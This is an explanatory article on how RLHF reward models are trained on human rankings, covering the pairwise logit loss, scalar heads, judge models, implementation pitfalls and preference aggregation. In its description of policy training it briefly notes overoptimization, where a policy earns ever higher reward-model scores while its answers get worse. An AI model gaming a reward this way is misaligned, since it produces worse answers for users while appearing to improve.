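# Reward models trained on human rankings: the pairwise logit loss, and why grouping all pairs from one prompt reduces overfitting

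## What is a reward model, and why is it trained on rankings?

A reward model is a language model modified to output a number instead of text. Given a prompt and an answer, it produces a score that predicts how much people would like the answer. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until the answers they ranked higher tend to get higher scores. Developers then use those scores to train another language model, the one that users will talk to. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and named RLHF as its training method.

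Suppose someone asks a language model how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the model produces four answers. Answer A gives ten minutes and clear steps, B gives only ten minutes, C gives a range of eight to fifteen minutes, and D gives two minutes. A careful reader would rank them A, B, C, D. A reward model that scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and -0.5 puts them in the same order.

### How a language model predicts text

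A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it outputs a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The probability of "boil ten minutes", for example, is the probability of "boil" as the first word, times the probability of "ten" after "boil", times the probability of "minutes" after "boil ten". In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model on a large amount of web text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually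 came next.

A pretrained language model produces a likely continuation of a text, which may not be an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Training on well-written answers mostly fixes this, because the model learns the form of a reply. However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that next-token training doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. An egg recipe with "two" in place of "ten" differs from a good one by a single token, but a person judging the whole answer easily catches the difference.

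### The three steps

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a pretrained language model, and then took the following steps.

1. Demonstrations. Paid workers wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. The training set held about 13,000 prompts.
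2. Reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, workers ranked several answers that OpenAI's models had generated. OpenAI took the model from the demonstration step, exchanged its output layer for one that gives a single number, and trained it on the rankings.
3. Policy. OpenAI trained the demonstration model further, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, to write answers that earn high scores from the reward model.

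The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and shifts toward the actions that earn more. The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Here the policy is the language model, and the reward for an answer is its score from the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. OpenAI also reduced the reward by a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the demonstration model. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Scores are unreliable for text that is very different, so the policy can earn ever higher scores while its answers get worse, a failure called overoptimization. Developers can repeat the reward-model and policy steps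 by having people rank new answers from the latest policy.

The recipe spread because of its results. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. These comparisons measure the combined effect of all three steps. Stiennon and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the reward model and the policy training. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations.

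A reward model stands in for human judges because training requires more judgments than people can practically give. Ziegler and colleagues' policies produced two million answers during training, but 5,000 human labels were enough to train a reward model that could steer a text's style. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues estimated that a learned reward reduces the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. A learned reward also makes it possible to train models on tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, collected in under an hour.

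### The vocabulary of training

A labeler is a person paid to compare or rank answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 of them after a screening test. When a labeler reads answers A and B to the same prompt and marks A as better, the two answers and that label form a pair. A ranking puts several answers in order of preference, such as A, B, C, D, which gives a label for each of the six possible pairs. K is the number of answers to one prompt that a labeler sees together, here 4.

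A computer trains a model on one batch of examples at a time and changes the model after each batch. Ziegler and colleagues trained reward models with batches of 8 labels for style tasks and 32 for summaries. From each batch, the computer calculates a loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions disagree with the labels, and works out which way to move each parameter to lower it. A gradient update moves the parameters a small step that way. For instance, if the model has wrongly scored D above C, an update on that pair raises C's score relative to D's. An epoch is one pass over all the training data, so with 5,000 labels in batches of 8, an epoch has 625 updates.

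Held-out data, also called validation data, are examples that developers keep out of training and use to test the model. Stiennon and colleagues held out about 5% of the Reddit posts they used. Ouyang and colleagues divided their prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both training and testing. Otherwise, if a customer had sent the egg question twice in slightly different words, one version could have ended up in training and the other in the test, and a good test result might have reflected memorization.

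Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. The scores 2, 1, 0.5 and -0.5 get all six egg pairs right. If answer C had scored 1.5, the model would have put it above B, and accuracy would have been five out of six, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. Real reward models do less well. The models trained by Ouyang and colleagues predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for labelers who had supplied training data and 69.6% for labelers who had not. The labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

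Log loss also takes account of how sure the model is. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If A scores one point higher than B, the usual formula gives a 73% chance that a labeler prefers A. The log loss is then 0.31 if the labeler prefers A and 1.31 if the labeler prefers B. A model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.69.

Overfitting means that a model fits its training labels better but predicts held-out labels worse. This may not show up in its accuracy. Suppose two reward models each get seven of ten held-out pairs right. The first assigns 70% probability to its choice every time, and its average log loss is 0.61. The second has nearly memorized its training labels and assigns 99% to every choice, right or wrong. Its average log loss is 1.39, about twice what it would be if the model assigned 50% to each response.

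### Why labelers compare answers instead of grading them

A simpler plan would be to have each labeler give each answer a mark, say from 1 to 10, and train the model to predict the mark. Ziegler and colleagues tried this kind of absolute scoring in early experiments and found that people had difficulty making fine distinctions consistently. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with clips of simulated robots, and they give it as their main reason for collecting comparisons. Both groups report this from experience, without figures. Suppose one labeler gives the four egg answers 9, 8, 7 and 4, and a stricter one gives them 6, 5, 4 and 1. Comparisons don't require a shared scale, so these two labelers' comparisons would all agree, but a model trained on their marks would be given both 9 and 6 as targets for answer A. The same labeler may also be stricter in the morning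 than in the afternoon.

Comparisons carry less information than reliable scores would, so a reward model could learn less from them. To test this without human error, Christiano and colleagues trained one reward model on the true numerical reward of each clip and another on comparisons derived from those rewards. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. In similar tests on artificial tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful as numbers. Since comparisons did this well against perfect scores, the case for training on inconsistent human scores is weak.

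A ranking doesn't show how good the answers are. If all four egg answers had been wrong, the labeler would still have put one of them first, and Lambert notes that the preferred answer in such data is often just the least bad one. A plain ranking also doesn't show whether A beat B narrowly or by a wide margin. Some projects ask labelers how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but usually keep only the direction of the preference for training. Individual scores are still used in evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, asked labelers to rate the overall quality of finished models' answers from 1 to 7.

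The single score is also a simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends comparisons because they are often easier and more reliable than numerical rewards. It treats the score learned from them as a local approximation to a complicated process of judgment, and does not claim that human values really are numbers on a line.

### From clips to rankings, 2017 to 2022

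The form of the label changed several times in five years. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which behavior was better. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models and had labelers pick the best of four texts, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over more answers. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairs, this time using summaries of Reddit posts, and kept in close contact with their labelers to improve label quality. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time to collect comparisons faster, and found that whether the reward model overfitted depended on how they batched the resulting pairs.

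### Reward models in 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside reward models of this kind. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes three sources: trained reward models, rule-based checks, and language models that act as judges. A rule-based check compares a final answer with a known correct one, which suits arithmetic but fails where many different answers are right, as with a mathematical proof. A judge model reads the answers and evaluates them in words or scores. Trained reward models cover preferences that developers cannot easily write down as rules, including many preferences about an answer's tone and helpfulness.

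Many developers combine automatic checks with trained reward models. According to Lambert, the last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used automatic checks for reasoning problems and preference-trained reward models for general requests. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how the Qwen2.5-Math models learned from both a right-or-wrong check and a trained reward model's score. *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI's report on its model, lists rules, judge models and "outcome reward models" in a single training run. Developers often train outcome reward models on correct and incorrect solutions, so GLM-5 is stronger evidence that learned scores remain in use than that rankings do.

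Most trained reward models still learn from pairs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says the pairwise form "dominates current practice". People supply a shrinking share of the labels. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of a language model's label at under a cent, though leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. He also reports that judge models tend to trail trained reward models on reward modeling tests. Comparing seems to suit judge models better than grading, as it does human labelers. *RRC* (2026) observes that judge models rank answers better than they score them, builds the reward from their rankings, and reports more accurate and reliable rewards on six benchmarks.

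## How does a language model come to output a single number?

A pretrained language model already does most of the computation a reward model needs, so only its last layer has to change before training on rankings begins.

### From text to internal vectors

The program first joins the prompt and the answer into one text and splits it into tokens. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 possible tokens. For each token in the text, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers it learned in pretraining. The length of each vector is called the model's width, and it is 4,096 in a model of GPT-3's design with 6.7 billion parameters.

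The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using information from that position and the ones before it, so no vector contains anything about later tokens. At first, the vector for "ten" in "boil the egg for ten minutes" represents only the word. By the last layer, it can reflect that ten is a boiling time and that the question was about getting a firm yolk.

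### Replacing the output layer

The last layer of a text-generating model, called the unembedding layer, holds 4,096 weights for each of the 50,257 tokens, or about 206 million in total. To get the value for one token, the model multiplies each number in the internal vector by the matching weight for that token and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the 50,257 values into probabilities for the next token.

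A reward model has a single list of 4,096 weights in its place, called the scalar head. If h is the internal vector, w the list of weights and b one extra adjustable number, the score is

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

Suppose the vector for egg answer B had only three numbers, 0.5, -1 and 2, and the head's weights were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. If b were zero, the score would be 0.2 - 0.2 + 1 = 1, which is B's score in the running example. The head applies no softmax, so a score can be any real number.

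The exchange removes about 3% of the model's parameters. Training then adjusts the head and usually the layers beneath it. Ouyang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 1,000 tokens, so a single score may cover several hundred words.

### Why the score comes from the last token

The scalar head can produce a number at any position, but only the number at the last position depends on the whole answer. If answers A and D both begin "Boil the egg for", their vectors are identical up to that point, and so are the numbers the head calculates from them. Developers therefore add an end-of-text token to each answer and use the number at that token as the score.

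Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work with open models and recorded the details that can go wrong. Their training loss used only the value at the end token, so the values at other tokens have no defined meaning. Those values were almost always negative. For one summary, the head produced -4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark, and the actual score, 0.65, at the end token.

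Padding makes it easy to read the wrong position. Texts in a batch must have the same length, so the program adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. Huang and colleagues' program finds the first padding token and steps back one place to reach the end token. Many projects use the same token for padding and for the end of a text. The search would then stop at the end token and step back to the word or punctuation mark before it, giving 0.24 instead of 0.65 in the example above. A shared token also causes a problem in the demonstration step. Training code normally ignores padding, so it ignores the end token too, and the model doesn't learn to stop writing.

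Which side the padding goes on matters much less. Reward model training puts it on the right, while text generation needs it on the left of the prompt. Once the code ignored padding on either side, the average score of Huang and colleagues' largest reward model differed by about 0.0005 between the two sides.

An answer may also lack an end token because the policy reached its length limit before finishing. The reward model was not trained on such texts, and its score for them is undefined. Huang and colleagues give them a fixed score of -1, which would be below D's score of -0.5 in the egg example. The penalty also encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

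### Starting weights and random seeds

Most of a reward model's weights come from an already trained model, but the scalar head is new. Stiennon and colleagues drew its starting weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(width + 1), here 1/4,097. If the numbers in the internal vector are typically around 1 in size, the first scores will be too, whatever the model's width. Huang and colleagues call the published formula a typo because the original code uses 1/√(width + 1). The two agree if the published formula is a variance and the one in the code is a standard deviation.

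A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the head's starting weights and the order of the examples. Stiennon and colleagues found that both of these affected the results, so they tried 3 to 10 seeds and kept the reward model that did best on held-out data.

In Huang and colleagues' runs, the random seed had little effect on accuracy on held-out summaries. Average accuracy across four seeds was 62.8% for a reward model with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% for one with 2.8 billion and 68.9% for one with 6.9 billion, and the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Picking the best of ten seeds would therefore gain roughly half a point over the average. Seeds mattered more on news articles, which were absent from the training data, and the smallest model's accuracy on them had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The overall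 level of the scores also varied a lot between seeds, but this doesn't change any ranking, and developers usually shift the scores afterward so that reference answers average zero.

### Which model to start from, and how large

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared three starting points for the InstructGPT reward model: plain GPT-3, the model from the demonstration step, and a GPT-3 model with extra training on public language tasks such as question answering. All three gave similar results. The standard recipe starts from the demonstration model, but their final reward model started from the third option, mostly for historical reasons.

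Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size, including one with 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out rankings, but their training was less stable. This was a problem because the reward model's weights were also the starting point for PPO's value function, a network that predicts partway through an answer what reward the finished answer will earn. Using 175 billion parameters for both the reward model and the value function would also have required far more compute during policy training. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at many different step sizes and led to equally strong policies.

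The choice of 6 billion parameters was therefore practical, and it doesn't show that size is unimportant. Huang and colleagues' larger reward models were clearly more accurate, although the second increase in size helped less than the first. Agreement with GPT-3.5's preferences followed the same pattern, rising from about 40% to 73% and then to 77%.

### Keeping the text-predicting layer

A random head can also cause early updates to distort what the layers beneath it learned in pretraining. These updates move the internal vectors in a direction set by the head's weights, which are arbitrary at the start of training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists this distortion among the weaknesses of scalar reward models because it can make them less reliable on data unlike their training set.

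One possible remedy is to freeze the pretrained layers and train only the head. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a 2-billion-parameter model and 400,000 pairs. The frozen model reached 63.8% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training, so the pretrained vectors evidently need to change.

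Their own proposal keeps the text-predicting layer and places the reward head beside it. Both use the same internal vectors, and training minimizes a combined loss:

total loss = (1 - α) × reward loss + α × text loss

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the scoring loss and the text loss. In the simplest version, the text loss falls when the text-predicting layer assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer. The vectors must then stay useful for writing text as they become useful for scoring it. A term added to a loss to restrain a model in this way is called a regularizer.

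With 400,000 pairs, the regularizer raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on the familiar collection and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It helped most when labels were scarce. With 40,000 pairs, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on RewardBench, a test collection covering chat, safety and reasoning, from 68.2% to 78.3%. Ordinary training reached only 76.3% with ten times as many pairs.

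*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same kind of regularizer to two other models, with less favorable results. RewardBench accuracy rose from 74.1% to 77.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model but fell from 72.8% to 71.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The benefit seems to depend on the model, so a developer would have to test it on each one.

### Judging by generating text

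Judge models, also called generative reward models, keep the text-predicting layer and have no scalar head. Wang and colleagues' version receives a prompt, two answers and an instruction to output "A" if the first answer is better and "B" if the second is. The probability of "A" is used as the degree of preference for the first answer. To score a single answer, the program compares it with a reference answer, repeats the comparison with the order reversed, and averages the two results to get a number between 0 and 1.

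Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same 400,000 pairs, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They also tested their full method, GRAM, which first trains the judge to write pairs of answers, using no preference labels, and later trains it on slightly softened labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Held-out pairs from the same collection | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
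|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar head with regularizer | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Judge model | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain scalar model was better on data like its training set and worse on everything else. The 3-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that mapping an answer straight to a score is easy to overfit, while judging two answers in one text is harder and forces the model to learn something more general. That is plausible, but the judge also has the advantage of seeing both answers at once, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

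The judge's advantage may not carry over to policy training. *RRC* found that a judge model ranked answers clearly better than a scalar model trained on the same data, but most of that lead disappeared when its probabilities were used to train a policy. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, those probabilities often end up close to 0 or 1, so a narrow win and a clear one earn nearly the same reward. *RRC* instead rewarded each answer by the number of rivals it beat, so the egg answers A, B, C and D would earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. This change raised the policy's result on AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, from 35.8% to 41.3%. Unlike scores from a scalar head, which always have an order, a judge's comparisons can form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the method needs an extra step to resolve such conflicts.

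The scalar head's main advantage is speed, since it needs only one pass through the network for each answer. A judge that outputs a single token is about as fast, but one that writes out its reasoning is much slower. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, measured 0.12 seconds for a one-token judgment by an 8-billion-parameter model and 27 seconds for a judgment with reasoning. Judging the two million answers in Ziegler and colleagues' training one at a time would take under three days at the faster speed and about 20 months at the slower one.

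The reasoning raised the judgments' average accuracy on three benchmarks from 77.6% to 84.2%. Wu and colleagues then had the model write reasoning only when its quick judgment was uncertain, which gave 84.3% accuracy with 22.5% fewer tokens.

A scalar model can make up much of the difference with more data. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base, averaged 83.2% on those benchmarks. Its developers used about 20 million labels, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 pairs. It scored 93.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.9% for their reasoning model, but only 82.6%, compared with 88.2%, on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and for bias toward style.

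Scalar scores also seem to be more consistent. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each called for one of four answers in different styles. The same Skywork model chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs, and a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters, asked to rank all four answers, did so in 69.8%. When Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning, the Skywork model ranked the answers identically under all three wordings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the larger model. The larger model had no special training as a reward model, though, so Wang and colleagues' comparison on equal data is better evidence about the two designs.

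## Why does the loss use only the difference between two scores?

When comparing two answers, a labeler says which is better but doesn't score either one. Because there are no correct scores to compare with the reward model's scores, the loss measures how well those scores predict the labeler's choice. The prediction comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers one answer to the other.

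### From odds to a loss

Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players, and the statisticians Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive it, and one of the simplest starts from odds.

The odds of A over B are the probability that a labeler prefers A divided by the probability that they prefer B. Assume that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they are then 6 to 1 for A over C. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so log odds add up along the chain. As Good showed in 1955, this means that each answer must have a number of its own, and that the log odds are the difference between two of these numbers. The numbers are the scores:

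log odds of A over B = r(A) - r(B)

The sigmoid function, written σ, converts log odds into a probability:

probability of A over B = σ(r(A) - r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))

In the running example, A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted odds that A is preferred are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%.

Training looks for the scores that make the collected labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into something to minimize. For one pair, this gives the pairwise logit loss:

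loss = -log σ(r(preferred answer) - r(other answer))

If the labeler prefers A, the loss is 0.313. Equal scores would give 0.693, the log loss of a 50% guess. Some papers write the same loss as log(1 + e^(r(other) - r(preferred))). Stiennon and colleagues' paper on summarization prints it as log σ(r(preferred) - r(other)), without the minus sign that belongs in front, so minimizing the formula as printed would train the model to score the worse summary higher.

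Lambert points out that maximizing the average probability of the labels, without the logarithm, would be a different objective. It would penalize confident mistakes far less.

### Perceived worth with random error

The same formula also follows from assumptions about how a labeler chooses. Suppose each answer has a fixed true worth, and the labeler perceives that worth plus a random error. The labeler picks the answer with the larger perceived worth. If answer A has a true worth of 2 and answer B has a true worth of 1, the labeler picks B only if B's error exceeds A's by more than 1, the difference between their true worths.

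How often this happens depends on the distribution of the errors. If the errors are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the difference between two of them has a logistic distribution. The chance of picking A is then again the sigmoid of the score difference, or 73%, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Economists call this the binary logit model of choice, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. If the labeler ranks all four answers by perceived worth, the same errors give the Plackett-Luce model of whole rankings.

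If the errors follow a normal distribution, the formula is slightly different and is called the Thurstone-Mosteller model. With the same overall spread of errors, it predicts 71% for A over B instead of 73%, and both models predict 92% for A over D. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data very similarly, so the exact shape of the error distribution matters little.

The derivation from odds requires odds to multiply along every chain of answers, but it needs no assumption about how labelers think. The derivation from random error requires a true worth for each answer and independent errors with the same spread for every answer and prompt. Equal spread is doubtful, since labelers may agree more about boiling times than about jokes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) drops this assumption and has the model predict a spread for each answer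 as well as a score. Under its formula, a score difference of 1 gives a 76% preference for the higher-scored answer if both answers have a standard deviation of 1, and 59% if both have a standard deviation of 3.

The loss also treats every label as independent. Pairs taken from one labeler's ranking are not, because they share answers and the labeler's errors.

### Scoring answers that nobody has compared

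A chess player plays many games, so a rating can be a separate number fitted to that player's results. Public chatbot leaderboards work the same way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each chatbot appears in over 26,000 comparisons on average.

Reward model training has far fewer comparisons per answer, often just one, and the finished model must score answers that no labeler has seen. It can do this because it calculates each score from the answer's text. Training on a comparison that D loses for giving two minutes also changes the scores of other answers with wrong cooking times. Sun and colleagues proved that scoring from text in this way can recover the true score differences, given enough comparisons. Their proof covers a network that takes fixed internal vectors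 as input. It assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that true worth varies smoothly with those vectors, and that few comparisons are very one-sided.

### How hard each pair pulls

The gradient of the loss shows how strongly a pair changes the two scores. If p is the predicted probability of the labeler's actual choice, the loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other answer's score down, each with strength 1 - p. The table gives this strength for a pair in which the labeler preferred A.

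| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted preference for A | Loss | Pull (1 - p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| -1 | 27% | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| -5 | 0.7% | 5.007 | 0.993 |

The gradient on each score would be 2.7 times as large if the model had scored B one point above A instead of A one point above B. For a correctly ordered pair, the gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so a larger gap always lowers the loss.

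The size of an update also depends on the text of the answers. Training changes the scores by changing the network's weights, and *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient on those weights grows with the distance between the two answers' internal vectors. For the weights of the scalar head, the gradient is exactly the pull times the difference between the two vectors. Answers B and D differ mainly in one word, "ten" or "two", so their vectors may be close together. The pair would then cause only a small update, even if the model had ordered it wrongly.

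Xie and colleagues found this pattern on the RewardBench test collection. Among pairs with nearly the same pull, gradients still increased with distance. Reasoning pairs, which often differ by a single mistake, had the closest vectors and the weakest gradients. Giving distant pairs less weight and close pairs more improved results on the reasoning category by more than 5%.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

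The egg answers score 2, 1, 0.5 and -0.5. Adding 100 to every score would not change the differences between them, so every predicted probability and every loss would stay the same. The labels therefore cannot determine where zero should be. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves the general case, where the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt.

The loss does depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling all four scores would raise the difference between A and B from 1 to 2 and the predicted preference for A from 73% to 88%.

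The scalar head adds a number b to every score, and b cancels when the loss subtracts one score from another. The rankings therefore don't determine b, and developers can choose it after training. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the scores of answers written by their labelers averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written reference summaries. If those scores had averaged 3.2, they would have subtracted 3.2 from every score. A positive score then means, roughly, that the model rates an answer above the average human-written one.

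In theory, policy training doesn't need this step. Training balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* derives the policy that strikes the best balance:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means the answers' terms are rescaled to add up to 1. Adding 100 to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels.

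In practice, the zero point can matter for two reasons. First, PPO approaches the best policy through many small steps based on sampled answers, and a large constant in every reward can make those steps noisier until the value function learns to predict it. Second, fixed rewards must be set relative to a known zero point. Huang and colleagues gave unfinished answers a reward of -1, which works as a penalty if finished answers score around zero. If finished answers scored around -10, the policy would learn never to finish.

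### Comparing scores across prompts

Subtracting one constant from all scores doesn't put different prompts on the same scale. If egg answer A scores 2 and a poem written for another prompt scores 3, the loss gives no reason to think the poem is the better answer. This matters when developers use scores to pick the best examples from a large dataset, but not when a program picks the best of several answers to one prompt.

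*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variation in scores from six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. Human ratings of the same answers showed almost no variation between prompts.

Subtracting each prompt's average score made selection worse on a second dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had each model keep the top-scoring 30% of about 1,500 answers. Using raw scores, the kept answers had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting prompt averages, estimated from other answers, lowered those ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Human ratings varied between prompts, and the raw scores evidently captured some of that variation, possibly because the same network scores every prompt, so a fault it learns to penalize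 on one prompt also lowers scores on others.

A developer who needs scores that are comparable across prompts can train a model to produce them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models on human ratings, with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the term raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.12 points, but accuracy within prompts fell from 76.1% to 75.3%.

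Labels that compare answers to different prompts would also connect the scales. Sun and colleagues tried this, using an existing reward model instead of people to provide the labels. These cross-prompt labels produced better reward models than the same number of labels on pairs from the same prompt, especially when the two answers to a prompt were very similar. But people may find it much harder to compare an egg recipe with a poem than with another recipe, a difficulty the reward model doesn't have.

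### Can preferences go in a circle?

The score differences around any cycle of answers, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A, always add up to zero, so the model's log odds must too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly only if the preferences' log odds add up to zero around every cycle, but developers fit the model whether or not they do.

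A group can break this rule even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. The loss is lowest when the model gives all three answers the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair.

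*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that one person's preferences can also be circular if different qualities decide different comparisons. A labeler might choose A over B for its clear steps, B over C for its precision, and C over A because it is shorter. Asking for a ranking prevents this within a single task because the labeler has to put all the answers in one order.

Smaller violations don't always change the order. Suppose labelers preferred A to B, B to C and A to C 73% of the time in each case. The log odds would all be about 1, but the third should be 2 because score differences add. With equal numbers of each pair, the fitted model would predict about 66%, 66% and 80%. It would still rank A, B and C correctly, but all three probabilities would be wrong.

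Some newer methods don't assign each answer a single score. Nash learning from human feedback, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes as a game between two policies, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the voting example, that policy would give each answer a third of the time. Other methods use a model that reads two answers together and can represent circular preferences directly. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), the computation needed to rank answers with such models grows with the square of the number of answers. For example, nine answers form 36 pairs, whereas a model that scores each answer separately needs to produce only nine scores.

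Passing the circle test doesn't show that a score measures quality. If labelers habitually favor a familiar format, their preferences may still fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the score will partly reflect that habit.

### What if people want different things?

Suppose 55 of 100 labelers like clear steps and rank three of the egg answers A, B, C, from best to worst. The other 45 want a short reply and rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, while B beats C by 100 to 0. Across the three comparisons, A gets 110 votes, B gets 145 and C gets 45.

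A reward model trained equally on all three pairs would score B highest, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites Siththaranjan and colleagues' general result that the loss ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others.

Choosing B is defensible, since nobody ranked it last. But the choice of loss has decided whose preferences should win, and the developers may not have noticed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares this to a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for weighing people's interests against each other. It also warns that labelers could gain by misreporting their preferences. Developers can choose another rule. Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that reweighting the pairs in the loss can make the result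 follow the majority in each pair.

A single score also hides how labelers are split. A predicted preference of 55% could mean that everyone finds A and B almost equal or that two groups firmly disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the kinds of labelers in a dataset requires rankings of at least three answers, not just separate pairs.

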